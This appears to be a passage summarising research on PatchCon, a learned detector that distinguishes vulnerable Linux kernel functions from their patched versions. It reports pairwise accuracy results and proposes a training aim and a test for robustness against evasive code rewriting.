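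Lu and colleagues tested PatchCon on 4,314 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions from the Linux kernel. They measured pairwise accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the detector flags the vulnerable version and clears the patched one. A detector that flags everything scores zero, and one that flips a coin for each function averages 25%. The best earlier model they reproduced scored 20.6%. PatchCon scored 32.6%, which is clearly better and comparable to a more expensive method based on GPT-4o, but it still got about two-thirds of the pairs wrong. It also had higher pairwise accuracy than the reproduced models on vulnerabilities disclosed after its training data ended.

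PatchCon is designed to recognise fixes, and the evaluations Lu and colleagues list don't include evasive rewriting. To handle both problems, a detector would have to give a vulnerable function a vector closer to that of a heavily rewritten copy than to that of its patch, even though the patch usually shares more of its text. Training could combine the two aims by pulling the vectors of a function and its rewritten copies together while pushing the patch's vector away.

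A suitable test would rewrite both members of each pair and count the pair as correct only if the detector flagged every version of the vulnerable function and cleared every version of the patched one. Huang and colleagues came closest by rewriting their paired test set, but they report average changes in F1, which don't show how many pairs a detector would get right under every rewrite.
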